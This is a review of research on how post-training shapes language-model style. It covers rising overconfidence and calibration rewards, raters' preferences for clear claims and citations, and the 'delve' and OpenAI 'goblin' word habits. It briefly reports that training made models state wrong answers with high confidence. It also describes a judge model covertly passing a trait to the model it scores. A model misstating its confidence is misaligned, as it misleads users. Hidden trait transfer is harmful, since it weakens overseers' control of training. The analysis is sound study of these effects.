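| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Each training stage made the model more confident, in both right and wrong answers. High-confidence errors became about 14 times as common, but much of that increase came from the model giving more confident answers overall. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already doubled that share before any preference training, so raters' choices between answers can't be the only cause. The share rose further under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward depends on a program's check, so human taste in wording can't explain that rise.

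Part of the effect also depends on the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested three other tuned models with and without the usual chat format. Dropping the format removed about half of the increase in high-confidence errors for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters, but their counts support this for Mistral at best. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether tuning lowered or raised the models' accuracy, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

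The prompts left room only for a name, not a hedge, so these results do not directly measure wording. A reader sees the same name whether the model gave it a probability of 40% or 99%. Zhou and colleagues found another sign that calibration and wording are separate problems. Raising the sampling temperature, which spreads a model's choices over more tokens, can improve the calibration of its probabilities, but in their tests the models were still more likely to produce strengtheners than hedges.

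### Remedies

The most direct way to reduce overconfident wording is to tell a model to admit uncertainty. Huang and colleagues instructed LLaMA-3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. The instruction mostly made the model withhold correct answers. It kept only 65.2% of them, while its high-confidence errors fell by just 5.6%, from 324 to 306.

Developers can also change the preference data. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more examples with suitable hedges and training annotators to recognize their bias against uncertainty. Swapping the labels on some pairs might also help, though they warn that it could introduce new biases. Ouyang and colleagues expected that collecting examples on which their model failed would greatly reduce its excessive hedging. Another option is to correct the reward model, and the linear-probe method described earlier reduced the penalty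 on hedged answers. But none of these changes makes hedging depend on how likely the model's answer is to be correct unless the data or the reward also records whether the hedge was justified.

Huang and colleagues' own remedy acts on token probabilities. In standard DPO, widening the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers always lowers the loss, however wide the gap already is. Their version stops widening the gap at a ceiling of at most 3.8, where the model already predicts the rater's choice with 98% probability. The ceiling is lower when the reference model is less certain of its answer.

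Mistral-7B made 1,615 high-confidence errors before this training. After one pass through the training data, it made 1,630 without the ceiling and 1,591 with it, a reduction of 2.4%. After eight passes, it made 2,409 without the ceiling and 1,559 with it, a reduction of 35%. The ceiling therefore mostly prevented new errors and removed few existing ones. It limits the harm from training for too long on the same pairs, but it doesn't teach a model to write "I think" when it is unsure.

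*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards models for stating their confidence accurately. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100%, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.6 whatever the model stated, so it gives no reason to be honest about doubt. Damani and colleagues report that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

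To reward wording in the same way, a developer would have to assign a number to each phrase. The reliance rates from Zhou and colleagues are a possible starting point. Participants relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time, "I believe it's" 64% and "I am certain it's" 96%. But a reliance rate isn't a probability of being right, and a study of 25 people in one country can't show what a phrase means to everyone.

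The formula also needs a value for c, so it works only for questions whose answers someone can check. For advice or a disputed interpretation, developers still have to ask raters or an LLM judge to decide whether a hedge was justified, without a correct answer for comparison.

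## Prominent claims and explicit conclusions

An answer can be accurate and well organized and still leave its reader searching for the main point. Raters might reward answers that avoid this, but "clear" can describe several different things. Suppose a user asks which of two loans costs less overall, and the correct answer is loan B. An answer could be clear in four ways:

- It puts the main claim first, opening with "Loan B costs less" and giving the calculation afterwards.
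- It makes the main claim stand out visually, for instance in bold text or on a line of its own.
- It commits to one position, instead of describing the merits of each loan without choosing.
- It ends by stating its conclusion, instead of stopping after the last step of the calculation.

An answer can have any of these properties without the others. It can open with its claim and never return to it, or use a lot of bold text without making a definite claim. Most preference data don't separate these properties. The dataset features about directness mostly concern whether the model answers at all, Compar:IA's figures count bold text wherever it appears, and the assertive and cautious answers that crowd workers checked differed in content as well as tone.

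A brief search found no study in which people rated answers that differed in only one of these four properties, though the search was too limited to show that none exists. Zhang and colleagues came close for visual emphasis by deleting bold marks and keeping every word, but only models judged the results, and the marks were not necessarily on the main claim. The closest test of commitment is the one with vague answers, which reward models chose more often than people did, but those answers also differed in content.

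The closest study of position is *LLMAdBench* (2026), which varied where an advertisement appeared in an answer. When the advertisement had no label, placing it at the end received 28% of people's overall preference and 69% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a label, the figures were 36% and 85%. Readers may want an advertisement out of the way, so these results are weak evidence of where they want the main claim. But the gap between people and Claude suggests that LLM judges would be poor substitutes for people in a test of position.

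### Stated conclusions in persuasive messages

Communication researchers have long tested whether a persuasive message should state its conclusion. O'Keefe's *Standpoint explicitness and persuasive effect* lists reasons a writer might leave it out. An explicit conclusion may insult readers by stating the obvious, seem too insistent, or give them one more thing to object to. Readers who work out the conclusion for themselves may also find it more convincing.

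Experimenters have tested two ways of making a conclusion less explicit. One is to omit it, as in an experiment that compared public service announcements about AIDS with and without an explicit recommendation to use condoms. The other is to state it only in general terms, as in an experiment that compared general advice on dental care with detailed advice.

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each pooling many experiments on one feature of a message. The table shows five of them. The correlation r measures how much more persuasive the first version was than the second, with 0 meaning no difference. The last column is the range in which a similar new study's result would probably fall.

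| Versions compared | Studies | Average r | 95% range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion stated or omitted | 17 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Recommendation specific or general | 18 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.35 |
| Arguments explicit or implicit | 18 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Information sources named or omitted | 13 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Two-sided or one-sided | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |

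Stating the conclusion made messages slightly more persuasive on average. If persuasion follows a bell curve, an r of 0.10 means a random reader of the version with a conclusion would be more persuaded than a random reader of the other version about 56% of the time. But the range of effects expected in a new study includes negative values, so stating the conclusion will sometimes make a message less persuasive.

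An earlier summary, *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), reports no evidence that the effect depended on the audience's education or prior agreement. The type of message may matter more. According to *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising* (2010), a meta-analysis from 1998 found no advantage for explicit conclusions in advertisements, where the conclusion is always to buy the product. Perhaps a stated conclusion helps mainly when readers might otherwise miss it. If so, ending with a conclusion should matter less in a three-line answer about loans than in a long comparison of pension plans.

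The studies of two-sided messages, which mention opposing arguments, have some bearing on commitment. The messages' average effect of zero combines two small, opposite effects. In the 2002 summary, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages (r = 0.08, 42 studies), while those that did not refute them were slightly less persuasive (r = −0.05, 65 studies). So discussing the other side need not weaken a message, provided that the writer replies to it. But all of these messages argued for a position, and none was like an answer that describes both loans and declines to choose.

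These experiments also measured persuasion, through beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, rather than how highly people rated an answer. A rater can find an answer excellent without changing their mind, or accept its conclusion and still mark it down as too blunt. The experiments on conclusions compared stating a conclusion with omitting it, so they can't show whether it should come first or last.

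### Raters and written forecasts

Researchers can use forecasting tournaments to compare what raters reward in an argument with the accuracy of the resulting forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a tournament on world events that ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities and could explain them in writing. In the final season, other forecasters followed a checklist of good forecasting practice to rate the usefulness of some of these explanations from 1 to 5.

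The analysis covered 58,104 ratings of 5,190 human-written explanations. GPT-4o scored each explanation for reasoning patterns such as using statistics or oversimplifying. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each forecast's squared error with that of the median of recent forecasts on the same question.

Ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.07), while a score built from the reasoning patterns reached 0.23. Length, measured as the square root of the word count, had a correlation of 0.62 with ratings but −0.03 with accuracy. Only one reasoning pattern, reliance on facts, correlated more strongly with ratings (0.64). When the researchers put length and 50 patterns into one regression, length had the largest weight in predicting ratings. Extreme confidence had the largest weight, a negative one, in predicting a forecast's accuracy, but almost none in predicting ratings.

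The checklist may explain part of the preference for length. It included comparison cases, key players, relevant norms and unlikely events, and covering more of these takes more words. Accuracy is also a noisy measure of reasoning, since a well-argued forecast can turn out wrong by chance. In a second study with different forecasters, raters judged only how helpful each explanation was, and their ratings predicted accuracy slightly better than the pattern score did (0.19 versus 0.16). Ratings therefore don't always perform as poorly as they did in the tournament.

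The study shows that raters can strongly favor longer explanations even when length is unrelated to accuracy, but it can't show how they treat conclusions. Raters saw each explanation without the probability it supported, so they often had to judge an argument without its conclusion. None of the 60 reasoning patterns recorded where the main claim appeared in the text.

### Citations beside a claim

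A citation gives a claim support that readers can see without opening the source. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how citations affected votes on a section of Chatbot Arena for models with web search. They collected 12,652 votes in about seven weeks and added citation counts to the Bradley–Terry model, just as style control adds length and layout.

Answers with more citations did better, with a weight of 0.209. If the unit is one standard deviation, the answer with more citations would win about 55% of votes between two equally strong models. The researchers also had a language model check, for roughly 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. The weight was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and almost the same, 0.27, for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

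Voters seem to have responded more to the presence of citations than to their content. But Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, and answers with more citations may also have contained more useful claims. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on related subjects, and others were attached to claims that went slightly beyond the source. A voter would have to read closely to notice these mismatches.

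*SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes between pairs of answers to scientific questions and found that the researchers preferred answers with relevant, correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, cast by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. After adjusting for the models, answer length and amount of unique content, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a similar increase in the variety of sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win.

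These results are a reason to test different kinds of raters separately. They don't resolve the question about prominent claims, because a citation can make a claim look better supported without making it easier to find.

### When clarity helps a reader check

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Every response opened with the answer and a level of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers varied what followed, giving no explanation, a short one or a long one. In the GPT-3.5 version, the short explanations had a median of 34 words and the long ones 115.

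Participants trusted answers with long explanations most, those with short explanations less, and those with no explanation least. But the explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, participants would have put more trust in the correct one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% by guessing. The evidence favoured no real difference between the 54% and the 57%.

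The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so they could hardly use the extra reasoning to find mistakes. They also estimated whether answers were correct rather than rating their quality. Still, the experiment shows that readers need some way to test a claim, even when the answer puts it first.

Wording that matched the model's own confidence did help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses that used "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low and "I am sure" when it was high. With these responses, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

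A clear claim can also help readers because, as O'Keefe points out, stating a position explicitly exposes it to scrutiny. A reader can test "Loan B costs less" by adding up the payments, but can't test "Each loan has its merits" that way. A rater who prefers the first answer may want a claim that can be checked, and a reward model that learned this preference would be learning something useful. The preference is harmful only if raters reward a clear claim just as much when it is wrong, or believe it more readily because it is prominent.

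### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could test this with questions that have checkable answers. For each question, the researchers would write one correct and one incorrect answer, then prepare two versions of each with the same content and only one property changed:

- To test position, they would move the sentence with the main claim from the end to the beginning, changing only connecting words such as "so".
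- To test emphasis, they would put the main claim in bold in one version and an equally long minor sentence in bold in the other. Raters who simply like bold text would then have no reason to prefer either version.
- To test a closing conclusion, they would end one version by restating the claim and the other with an equally long sentence that restates the question. This keeps the length the same.
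- To test commitment, they would keep the whole calculation and change only the verdict, from "Loan B costs less" to "Each loan has its merits".

The versions compared in the test of commitment can't have identical content, because the verdict is part of the content. Raters might prefer the committed version simply because it answers their question.

The researchers should edit the answers by hand where possible, because prompting a model to change one property tends to change others. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked three models to be concise and had an LLM judge compare their replies with ones written without that instruction. The judge rated the concise reply as more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used a similar design to test LLM judges, altering one attribute, such as references or formatting, in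 500 examples for each bias. The same approach would work with human judges.

The test would need two groups of raters. The first would see both versions of each answer side by side and choose the better one, as in ordinary preference data. This measures preference but can't show whether clarity helps people find errors, because a rater who spots a mistake in the clearer version knows that the other version contains it too. The second group would see only one version of each answer, rate it, and say whether it is correct.

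If a prominent claim raised the second group's ratings of correct answers and lowered their ratings of incorrect ones, it would be helping them check the answers. If it raised both equally, raters would be rewarding form whether or not the claim was true. That could still be reasonable if a prominent claim saves readers time, but the preference would be harmful if more people also accepted the wrong answers as correct. Developers could also score the same pairs with a reward model and compare the results with the raters' choices.

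### How many comparisons it would take

The effects are probably small, so the experiment must be large enough to detect them. Suppose that raters prefer one version 55% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of comparisons is

n = (1.96·√(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84·√(0.55 · 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The required number of comparisons grows quickly as the preference gets weaker, from about 190 for a 60:40 preference to about 4,900 for a 52:48 preference.

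These figures are for independent comparisons. In practice, each rater makes several, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each rater makes 20 comparisons with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many comparisons, or about 1,520 from 76 raters. Reusing the same questions would raise the number further.

Testing all four properties on correct and incorrect answers requires eight such sets, or about 12,200 side-by-side comparisons. Search Arena collected about that many votes in seven weeks, so a large voting site could run the experiment.

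Showing that the preference differs between correct and incorrect answers takes more data than showing that it exists. If raters chose the clearer version 55% of the time for correct answers and 50% for incorrect ones, detecting the difference would take about 1,565 independent comparisons for each kind of answer, twice as many as detecting the preference alone would.

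## Two word habits traced to training: “delve” and “goblin”

Single words are easier to study than the prominence of a claim, because a program can count them in millions of texts and no one has to judge what is clear. Researchers have tried to trace two words that ChatGPT uses unusually often to its training. "Delve" became notorious in 2024 as a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. "Goblin" began turning up in the answers of OpenAI's models in late 2025, and the company published an explanation in April 2026.

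### Finding the overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that had probably spread through scientific writing because of ChatGPT. They first compared how often each word appeared in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, in 2020 and in early 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common. Starting with the largest increases, they removed words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones.

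ChatGPT may not be responsible for all of these. "Mash" became ten times as common, for instance, but ChatGPT is not known for overusing it. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in the scientists' own. Juzek and Ward call these 21 the focal words, and they later repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the frequency of four of the words per million words.

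| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.2 | 14.4 | 183.2 | 23.0 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45.2 | 60.4 | 1,048.9 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44.2 | 163.0 | 316.1 |
| groundbreaking | 0.9 | 3.8 | 38.9 | 17.6 |

Even at GPT-3.5's rate, "delves" would appear in only about one in 27 abstracts of 200 words. The word stood out because scientists had hardly ever used it.

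GPT-4o-mini used "delves" much less than GPT-3.5 did, but it used "underscores" 17 times as often. Juzek and Ward don't know why. OpenAI may have intervened, or its raters may have tired of some words. The comparison is also inexact because GPT-4o-mini worked from GPT-3.5's summaries and had an extra instruction to act as a leading scientist.

### Why they suspected human feedback

ChatGPT probably did not pick up these words from the text it learned to predict, because they were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's abstracts. But OpenAI has not published its training data, so that text cannot be ruled out as the source.

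Juzek and Ward then compared a model before and after post-training. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B because OpenAI offers no suitable pair. They gave both versions the scientists' abstracts and GPT-3.5's, and calculated per-word entropy, their measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Post-training lowered the figure from 1.616 to 1.051 for the scientists' abstracts and from 1.633 to 0.886 for GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's abstracts were therefore slightly less predictable than the scientists' to the base model, but more predictable to the chat model.

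This fits the idea that post-training taught Llama some of the same habits as ChatGPT. But the measure covers whole abstracts, so the difference could come from sentence structure or anything else typical of ChatGPT. The test also can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF. The chat version of Llama 3 had almost equal figures for the two kinds of abstract, 1.174 and 1.165.

The researchers had another reason to suspect RLHF. Raters often work quickly and for low pay, and noticing an impressive word takes less time than checking an argument. If raters treated certain words as a sign of quality, a reward model could learn to give higher scores to answers that use them.

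### The first experiment: 201 participants in India

To test this, Juzek and Ward had GPT-3.5 write two versions of the same scientific abstract, one with at least three focal words and one with none. They prepared 30 such pairs, and in half of them the version with focal words had a form of "delve" in its first sentence. Little is known about who rates answers for AI companies, so the researchers recruited 201 people in India as stand-ins for those raters. Each person saw five of the pairs, mixed with ten in which neither version had focal words, and chose the abstract they preferred in each pair.

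After the researchers removed careless and implausibly fast responses, 607 choices remained. Participants slightly favoured the versions without focal words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without focal words about 58% of the time (p = 0.02). In the other pairs they chose it about 48% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

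The experiment found no general liking for the words, and participants disliked "delve", the opposite of what the theory predicts. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5's raters probably made most of their choices before that association existed. If so, a dislike of the word in 2024 is weak evidence of what those raters preferred.

The abstracts were also flawed because GPT-3.5 had to include focal words whether or not they suited the content. One abstract contained the claim that its findings "surpass previous knowledge". Participants may have been rejecting awkward sentences like this one rather than the word "delve". The researchers also decided to analyse the "delve" pairs separately only after they noticed how many there were.

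Finally, the experiment was too small to detect a slight preference. With 607 choices, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Detecting a 52.4% preference, the size the next study reported, would take about 3,400 independent choices.

### The second experiment: 400 participants, mostly in Africa

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied different words and generated the abstracts differently. They first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B each continue the opening halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3.

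The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the scientists had in the real second halves. The list included 28 of 32 words that earlier research had linked to language models. It also included some words that were there by accident, such as "radar", which the tuned version repeated when an abstract was about radar.

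The researchers then scored each word by dividing its percentage increase by 1,000, and scored each abstract by adding up its words' scores. The tuned Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers kept versions of 90 to 110 words that contained none of the original 21 focal words, including "delve", because participants might recognize those words. From these versions they chose 30 pairs with large differences in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, with almost identical lengths. Unlike the first experiment, this method did not force words into the text.

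The 400 participants came from countries where English is an official or widely used language, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. The researchers excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 choices. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time (p < 0.01).

Juzek and Ward call this a systematic preference, but the evidence is weaker than their p-value suggests. They calculated it as if every choice were independent, although each participant made as many as 20. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, which gave the same estimate, 52.4%, with a z-score of 33.2. That z-score measures the distance from 0%, but the relevant comparison is with the 50% expected by chance. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% about 1.5 standard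 errors above 50%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 55%, so the result is consistent with no preference.

The results for "nuanced" also fit poorly with the theory that raters' taste produced the tuned model's habits. The word had the largest increase of any, and a single use adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average total for a high-scoring version, so under this theory raters should especially like it. Yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", may have stood out as typical of AI writing. That is possible, but they made this comparison, which also produced the more favourable 54.5%, only after seeing the data.

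A slight preference, if real, would still matter because training with a weak KL penalty can turn it into a habit. But the preference here is for abstracts with many of these words, and some other feature of the abstracts may have caused it. Juzek and Ward matched the versions for length and saw no obvious differences in sentence structure, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

Neither experiment found that raters like "delve". Participants in the first tended to reject abstracts that opened with the word, and the second did not include it.

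### Does African English explain "delve"?

A popular explanation is that ChatGPT learned "delve" from contractors in Africa. In April 2024, *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern proposed that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in Britain or the United States, and that workers there passed it on through the examples they wrote. Willison (2024) called this "a pretty solid theory", though he described workers voting on answers instead of writing them. The two mechanisms differ because a worker could write "delve" out of habit without preferring answers that contained it. Juzek and Ward's experiments apply only to the voting explanation.

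Both versions require the word to be unusually common in the workers' English, and there is little sign of that so far. In their first study, Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English and found no national variety in which the focal words were especially frequent. But the corpus is too small to settle the question. It has only about a million words for most varieties, and if "delve" is as rare in them as it was in PubMed in 2020, it would appear about once in every two samples of that size.

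In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) used a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Across all countries, the phrase appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.7 in 2023. The study is better evidence against the theory, but news is not business English, and the ranking of countries may include articles from after ChatGPT's release.

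Anecdotal evidence suggests that "delve" is an ordinary word in Nigeria. When the American investor Paul Graham wrote in April 2024 that the word was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT existed. Their replies don't show that Nigerians use "delve" more than other English speakers do, or that it reached ChatGPT through them. Ugwuanyi also cites a study in which data workers from several countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, felt constrained by quality rules based on Western norms. Such rules would tend to keep local usage out of the training data.

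Juzek and Ward's African participants can't settle the matter, because no comparable group elsewhere judged the same abstracts. Their preference, if they had one, could reflect their age or how fast they read. Almost all of the 21 focal words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and younger raters may have taken to them earlier than other people did. The contractor theory is still an untested guess, and there is some evidence against it.

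Ugwuanyi is more concerned that the theory treats African English as a contaminant. People for whom "delve" is normal formal English also risk having their writing mistaken for a machine's.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Juzek and Ward, working outside OpenAI, had to infer how ChatGPT was trained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation by people who could inspect the rewards and the training data.

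After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines these as recurrent expressions or patterns "only weakly tied to local communicative need". A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to have them included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming. It gives no absolute rates, so the words may still have been rare.

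The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI had instructed Nerdy to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. The company thinks this explains some of the whimsy, but the word had become more common from one model to the next, so it suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

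OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to go through answers that models produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the rewards for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for answers that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It favoured the answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

That is good evidence that the reward favoured answers with goblins, but the word itself may not have been the reason, since those answers are probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again, as in the counterfactual tests of reward models, but it reports no such check. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

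The distinction hardly matters for training. If playful answers receive higher rewards and often contain the word “goblin”, reinforcement learning will make the word more common.

### How the habit spread and survived

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without them. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. To use invented numbers, mentions might have tripled from 30 to 90 per 10,000 Nerdy responses and from 0.4 to 1.2 per 10,000 others. A model uses the same parameters whatever its instructions, so a change to them that makes "goblin" more likely under one set of instructions can make it more likely under another.

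The habit could also pass through demonstrations. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers go into the data for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on that data learns the habit by imitation, without the reward. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its manner in the same way, but here OpenAI was passing on a habit of its own models.

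OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company doesn't say how many examples there were or report training a model without them, so the loop probably contributed to the habit, but it's unclear how much.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. The drop confirms that Nerdy responses had supplied many of them, but it doesn't show whether the reward caused the habit, because OpenAI withdrew the personality's instructions without retraining the model. For future training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words.

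These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*, one user found it hilarious that the model kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether GPT-5.5 got the habit from the fine-tuning data, from further training with the same reward, or from both.

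As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex's standing instructions not to mention such creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which made an exception when a creature was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction can suppress the word in one product, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command to remove the instruction for users who wanted the goblin references back.

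### Did anyone like the goblins?

OpenAI writes that "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but it doesn't say what produced those rewards. They could have come from people who compared answers, from a reward model trained on such comparisons, or from a language model that scored how nerdy an answer sounded. Only the first two would be evidence about human taste, and a reward model can still give high scores to things its raters didn't prefer.

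If a language model did the judging, the preference could have come from that model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which a judge model passed a trait to the model it was scoring. The part of the reward that carried the trait accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance, and removing it stopped the transfer. Nobody has shown that this happened with "goblin", but the result means that a word can spread through training even if no rater liked it.

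Juzek and Ward asked people what they preferred, but they never saw the preference data or the reward model behind ChatGPT, so they can't connect raters' choices to "delve" in its answers. OpenAI connected a reward to the words its products used, but published nothing on whether people preferred answers containing them. OpenAI's evidence about cause is stronger, although outsiders can't check its data. OpenAI could also check whether raters favored "delve" by counting how often they chose answers containing the word in the comparisons it used to train GPT-3.5.

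Even a direct test of raters might miss what users came to dislike. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a rater might reasonably choose an answer that contains one. The phrase becomes a tic only when it recurs across many answers, which a rater comparing two answers to one prompt can't see.

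## Where in training the style shifts

OpenAI could trace "goblin" because it had access to its own rewards and training data. Outsiders can trace habits in a similar way in open models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For Tülu 3 and OLMo, these include the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers give each checkpoint the same prompts and compare the answers. If a habit is rare after SFT and common after DPO, it probably came from DPO.

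The step from the base model to SFT is the hardest to interpret. Researchers usually give a base model only the beginning of a document. The later checkpoints get the same text in a chat format, with an instruction to continue it, so part of any difference may come from the prompt. The base model may also have already picked up an assistant's style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) includes the older base model davinci-002 in its comparison because newer base models may have trained on text from other language models.

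The amount of text also affects these comparisons. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, compared base and tuned versions of eight Llama and Gemma models in everyday dialogues. The tuned models had 56% higher odds of reusing a grammatical pattern from the other speaker's last turn, but their replies contained more patterns that could match. Among replies with equal numbers of patterns, the tuned models' odds were about 40% lower.

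### The grammar of tuned models

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They asked for 500 more words in the same style, then compared each continuation with the human author's next 500 words on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. The table shows four features that GPT-4o used more than people did.

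| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Leaning on the rail, she waited" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he left surprised nobody" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "destruction", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "clear and simple" | 1.9 times |

The tuned versions of Llama 3 also overused these features, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates. The 70-billion-parameter models showed much the same patterns of use as the 8-billion-parameter ones.

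The result is dense prose with many nouns. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern in essays, where language models used 14% more nouns than people did and half as many pronouns.

Vocabulary changed in the same way. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The tuned Llama models also overused "camaraderie", but less. The base models' most overused words look accidental. For example, Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

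These comparisons show that post-training moved Llama's style away from human writing, but not which stage was responsible, because Reinhart and colleagues tested only the base models and the finished ones.

### Using AI detectors to measure style

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined the stages of training. It measured style with AI detectors, programs that classify a text as human or machine writing. A detector can respond to combinations of features that nobody has named, but its output doesn't identify them.

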